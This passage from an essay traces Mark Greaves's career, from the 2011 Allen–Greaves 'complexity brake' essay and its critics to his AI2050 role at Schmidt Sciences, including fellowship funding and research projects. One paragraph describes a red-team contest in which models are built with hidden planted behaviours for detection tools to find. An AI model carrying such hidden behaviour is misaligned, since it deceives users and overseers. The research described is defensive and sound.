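They then argued that this science would come slowly, because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep revising their theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Allen and Greaves conceded that this must end some day, since the brain is finite. They also allowed that Kurzweil might be right about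 2045, but thought it highly unlikely. They forecast that by the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near".

Kurzweil (2011) answered within a week in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. His better arguments were about software and the brain. He argued that software had improved too, since a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, and better algorithms accounted for much more of the gain than faster processors did. He also argued that the brain could not be as intricate as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome is too small to specify each circuit separately. He put the compressed design information for the brain at about 25 million bytes.

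The planning example shows that algorithms can improve quickly on a well-defined problem, but Allen and Greaves were asking where the ideas for a *general* intelligence would come from. The genome argument is more interesting. A short genome can still produce a brain that is very hard to understand, so the argument doesn't show that brain science will be easy. But if the genome doesn't contain most of the brain's detail, the rest must come from growth and learning, and engineers might be able to imitate the learning without working out the detail first.

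In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the writer Lincoln Cannon argued that a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would think even if nobody knew how, because people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon accepted that the copy must capture the brain's activity as well as its structure, but expected scanners to capture both. Cannon's example, functional magnetic resonance imaging, was weak because it tracks blood flow in regions that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, and suspected that once an AI could make the inference about the tightrope walker, "Strong AI is likely not to be far off".

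### Does human-level AI need a science of cognition first?

The dispute depends mainly on this point. If it does, the complexity brake matters a great deal, and Kurzweil's hardware curves are a poor guide to when such an AI will arrive. If it doesn't, the brake could be real but slow only neuroscience.

Brain science has gone slowly. In the Allen Institute's *5 unsolved mysteries about the brain* (2019), Christof Koch, then president of the brain-research institute that Allen had founded, said "We don't even understand the brain of a worm". The worm has 302 neurons, and researchers had already mapped all their connections. A neuroscientist interviewed by Mind Matters (2025) did not expect a full understanding of the brain within ten years. These are individual opinions, but they fit what Allen and Greaves predicted. Koch's example also counts against Cannon's route, because a complete wiring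 diagram has not been enough to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour.

AI advanced without a theory of human thought. Developers trained large neural networks, which take some inspiration from the brain, to predict text, and then trained them further on tasks with answers that a computer could check. Current models easily answer the tightrope question. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. By late 2026, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and the same general-purpose models could write software and explain a poem. Researchers still understand only part of how these models work internally.

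This is strong evidence against the premise. Allen and Greaves dismissed building AI from scratch because AI programs were brittle and couldn't generalise, but later programs became far more general without the science they thought necessary. A narrower version of the premise can still be defended, because their claim was about software that could set off the Singularity, which nobody has built yet, and today's models fail at some things that people find easy. Perhaps building that software will require a real theory of intelligence. But anyone who argues this has to explain why training should stop working before then, when it has already taken AI well past the limits the essay described.

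The forecast has to be judged separately, since its date is more than seventy years away. It could come true for reasons the essay never gave, such as a shortage of computing power or a decision by governments to slow down. It has certainly become less likely, because its main support was the premise. The complexity brake might also apply to AI research itself. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at that rate for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. If AI systems can do much of the research on their successors, the supply of researchers could grow much faster than it ever has, and Allen and Greaves did not consider that possibility in any detail.

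Most of the replies addressed Allen alone, and it isn't known which parts of the essay Greaves wrote. Its scepticism fits his experience at Halo, where skilled people had spent hours on each page of a textbook and the result still failed on many new questions. Greaves doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the essay since, although AI2050, a research program at his present employer, focuses on what would have to happen for AI to benefit society greatly by the middle of the century.

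## From a national laboratory to funding AI research at Schmidt Sciences

After Vulcan, Greaves returned to managing research for the US government, in PNNL's National Security Directorate. He was there by December 2016 and had left by 2023, but his exact dates are unclear. An undated biography from the *Journal of Information Warfare* gives his title as Technical Director for Analytics, while PNNL's own page gives it as Strategic Advisor. The Org, a website that compiles organisation charts, lists both.

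Most of what is known about this period comes from his employer, PNNL. According to the laboratory, he led a five-year initiative on streaming data, such as sensor readings, which has to be analysed as it arrives. He was also principal investigator of a large effort by the national laboratories to detect nuclear proliferation with AI, and he ran projects for DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA.

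In a news item that was online by December 2016, PNNL named Greaves as one of six staff members who had released MaTEx, a free set of machine-learning programs that run in parallel on a cluster of computers. PNNL's Analysis in Motion Initiative, very likely the streaming-data initiative that Greaves led, funded the work. His contribution to the software isn't recorded, but machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, was a change from Project Halo's hand-written rules.

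### AI2050 and its hard problems

Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, launched AI2050 in February 2022 with a commitment of $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, conceived the program with James Manyika, and they still co-chair it. Manyika is a senior vice president at Google (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). The launch announcement doesn't mention Greaves, but he was the program's executive director by 2023.

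AI2050 gives researchers a scenario to explain. It is 2050 and AI has greatly benefited society, so what happened, and which problems did people solve along the way? Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, gives ten answers in four groups:

- Capabilities: overcome the scientific limits of current AI, fix its present faults (bias, false statements, poor security), and keep much more powerful systems safe and under control.
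- Impact: use AI against problems such as disease and climate change, handle its economic effects, and give countries and people outside the industry a share in developing it.
- Responsibility: do research and put AI to use responsibly in different cultures and settings, and manage misuse and rivalry between countries and companies.
- Co-evolution: help governments, schools and other institutions keep up, and work out what it means to be human once AI is powerful. For the last of these Manyika quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wondered how people would use their freedom if they no longer had to worry about money.

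The list is broad enough to cover almost any serious research on AI. Manyika also defines "solve" loosely, to include making dramatic advances or just staying well ahead of a problem as AI changes. This makes sense for problems like security, where attackers keep adapting. But it also means that no result could show that AI2050 had failed, whereas DARPA had given UltraLog percentages to meet.

Schmidt Futures promised in 2022 to update the list often. The version on AI2050's site dates from June 2023, before AI's recent successes in mathematics. It still gives new scientific conjectures as an example of something AI can't produce without a breakthrough.

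### How the fellows are chosen and paid

AI2050 chooses its fellows from closed nominations, so nobody can apply. According to AI2050's *Fellows Community*, the program usually reserves five places a year for senior fellows, who are established leaders in their fields, and fifteen for early career fellows, who are postdoctoral researchers or don't yet have tenure. It often exceeds both numbers. Staff assess the candidates and their proposals and arrange outside expert reviews, according to a Schmidt Sciences job notice, *Associate, AI2050*.

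The awards have become larger and longer. Schmidt Futures (2022) offered the first early career fellows up to $300,000 each over two years. Fellowships now last three years, and David Danks, a philosopher and 2026 senior fellow, will receive $1 million, according to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. Kohlhaas (2026) reported in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* that the 2026 fellows will share up to $16 million. If each of the six senior fellows gets $1 million, about $450,000 is left for each early career fellow.

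| Cohort | Senior | Early career | Fellows so far | Announced funding | Source of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 20 | Up to $4 million, early career only | Schmidt Futures |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | 46 | Up to $12.5 million | Schmidt Futures (senior), Schmidt Sciences (early career) |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | 71 | Up to $12 million | Schmidt Sciences |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | 99 | More than $18 million | Schmidt Sciences |
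| 2026 | 6 | 22 | 127 | Up to $16 million | Kohlhaas |

These sums come to about $62 million. The first five senior fellows would add roughly $5 million if they received as much as later ones. So the announced fellowships account for a little over half of the $125 million, and the five years are almost over. Some of the rest has presumably gone to running costs and to the extra grants available to fellows for joint projects and computing, and some may be unspent.

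### What the fellows work on

Adam Gleave, a 2025 early career fellow, runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. His project looks for hidden behaviour in models, whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident in training. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (FAR.AI, 2025) describes a two-stage contest in which a "red team" builds models with sophisticated hidden behaviours and researchers then develop tools to find and remove them. Because the researchers know what is hidden in each model, they can tell whether a tool has found it, which nobody can do with an ordinary commercial model. However, deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident.

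Miles Cranmer, another early career fellow of 2025, works on physics at Cambridge. AI models trained on physics data sometimes predict better than the best theories, but scientists can't see how. According to the Kavli Institute for Cosmology, Cambridge, Cranmer's group develops ways to turn what such a model has learned into a theory that people can read. For example, if a model has learned to predict the paths of planets, a researcher could search for a short equation that gives the same predictions, and might recover the law of gravity. Cranmer now wants to do this with large general models trained on scientific data, hoping to find laws that nobody knows yet. This is nearly the reverse of Project Halo, where people supplied the science to the program.

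Some of the newest projects return to the subject Greaves worked on at Boeing. Daniel Fried of Carnegie Mellon, a 2026 fellow, will study how teams of AI agents can check one another's commitments and communicate from explicit plans. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports that Sahar Abdelnabi will work on agents that trust each other too much. Agents built on language models can understand an indirect request for four widgets, which mostly removes the old problem with message labels, but they still can't be sure the other agent will deliver the widgets. Nothing suggests that Greaves steered the program towards this topic, which many researchers have taken up as AI agents have spread.

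### The wider job and the safety program

Schmidt Sciences first listed Greaves as Executive Director, AI2050. According to The Org, he took his current, broader post, Executive Director of AI and Advanced Computing, in February 2024, around the time AI2050 moved from Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences. Announcements in 2024 and 2025 still used the older title, so he seems to have kept it alongside the new one.

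Ryan Gajarawala now runs AI2050 day to day, including its strategy and the selection of fellows, according to his Schmidt Sciences staff biography. Greaves probably still has a good deal of influence over who is chosen. According to a job notice, the associate who manages the fellowships reports to the director of the AI institute and works closely with the director on assessing candidates.

The institute also has a program for AI safety research, first called AI Safety Science and now called Science of Trustworthy AI. James Fox leads it and used to direct research at the London Initiative for Safe AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*. In February 2025, AI2050 reported that Schmidt Sciences had awarded $10 million for AI safety research. That was one set of awards, and the program's full budget may well be larger.

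Both names suggest that the aim is more to understand how AI systems fail than to write rules for them. In one AI2050 project, Roger Grosse, a 2024 senior fellow, wants to estimate an upper limit on how often a model will do something harmful that is too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have about a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but 100 million conversations with users would include about 100 with dangerous advice. Running more tests is expensive, so a method that could estimate the rate from fewer conversations would be valuable.

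### His own statements since 2022

Greaves has made few public statements about AI in this job, and most are a sentence or two welcoming new fellows. In 2023 he said that the question behind AI2050 was how to get the most from AI while limiting its "potentially harmful and destabilising effects", according to H3D Foundation's *Prof Kelly Chibale Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. He didn't say which effects he meant. In December 2024 he spoke of "exponential growth in the speed of AI development". His 2025 statement was about the community the fellows had formed.

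The remark about speed is the most interesting because, in the 2011 essay he co-wrote, Greaves accepted exponential growth in hardware but not in the understanding that AI would need. Taken literally, the remark means progress is accelerating. But people often say "exponential" when they mean "very fast", and he gave no measurement or forecast, so the remark is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

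The stronger claims in the same announcements are Eric Schmidt's. He called AI "underhyped" in 2025, and said in 2026 that its direction "is not inevitable" and that researchers should confront risks before they become crises, as University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* reports. The optimism in the founding question also comes from Schmidt and Manyika, who conceived the program.

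### Does AI research need this money?

AI2050 says its fellowships support ambitious, often multidisciplinary work that benefits society but is typically hard to fund. This argument is strongest for research that companies have little reason to fund. Danks is studying how AI may change people's values while people are trying to build their values into AI. Kelly Chibale, a 2023 senior fellow in Cape Town, wants to fit drug discovery to the genetic diversity of African populations, whose patients are often too poor to interest large drug companies. The argument for Gleave's project is a bit different, because AI companies do have reason to look for hidden behaviour in their models. But they also have reason to play down what they find, so it helps if somebody else can check.

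It is less convincing for some of the famous researchers. Daniela Rus was already working on "liquid" neural networks, which can keep learning after their initial training, when AI2050 chose her in 2022. She has since founded a company, Liquid AI, based on them. Fei-Fei Li, a 2023 senior fellow, co-founded the company World Labs. Researchers like these can attract money from many places. A well-funded professor may still have an odd project that nobody else will support, but it's hard for outsiders to know how often that happens.

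The sums are also small by industry standards. Divided evenly, the 2026 awards come to about $190,000 per fellow per year, enough for one or two junior researchers and some computing. The largest technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. Fellows can't train leading models on such a budget, so the money matters most for work whose main cost is people's time, like Danks's, or work that can use existing models.

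A more serious worry is the donors' interests. One co-chair used to run Google, and the other, Manyika, is a senior executive there and compiled the list of problems used to judge what counts as relevant. Google would gain from some of the solutions and could lose from others, such as stricter control of the most capable systems. However, the list includes competition between companies and the governance of frontier AI, and AI2050 says that the work it supports is published and open-source. The donors have clearly not kept out people whose views are awkward for the industry, since the fellows include Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks, who have both warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But because nominations are closed, outsiders can't see who was passed over.

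The choice of fellows also fits poorly with one of the problems the program aims to address, which concerns people who have had no part in developing AI. In 2022 Schmidt Futures said that fellows would include researchers in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America. Of the 99 fellows named by 2025, 21 were at MIT or Stanford, one was at an African university and none were in Latin America, according to AI2050's list. Closed nominations probably make this worse, because people tend to nominate researchers they already know.

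It is too early to judge most of the research. According to the job notice, from 2024 or later, the new associate will "establish systems" for measuring AI2050's effectiveness, which suggests that the program had no settled way to measure it at least two years after its launch. Greaves cared about clear measurements at DARPA, but they are harder to get here because the work of a philosopher and a drug chemist cannot be judged by the same measure. AI2050 could still at least publish what each fellow set out to do and whether it worked.
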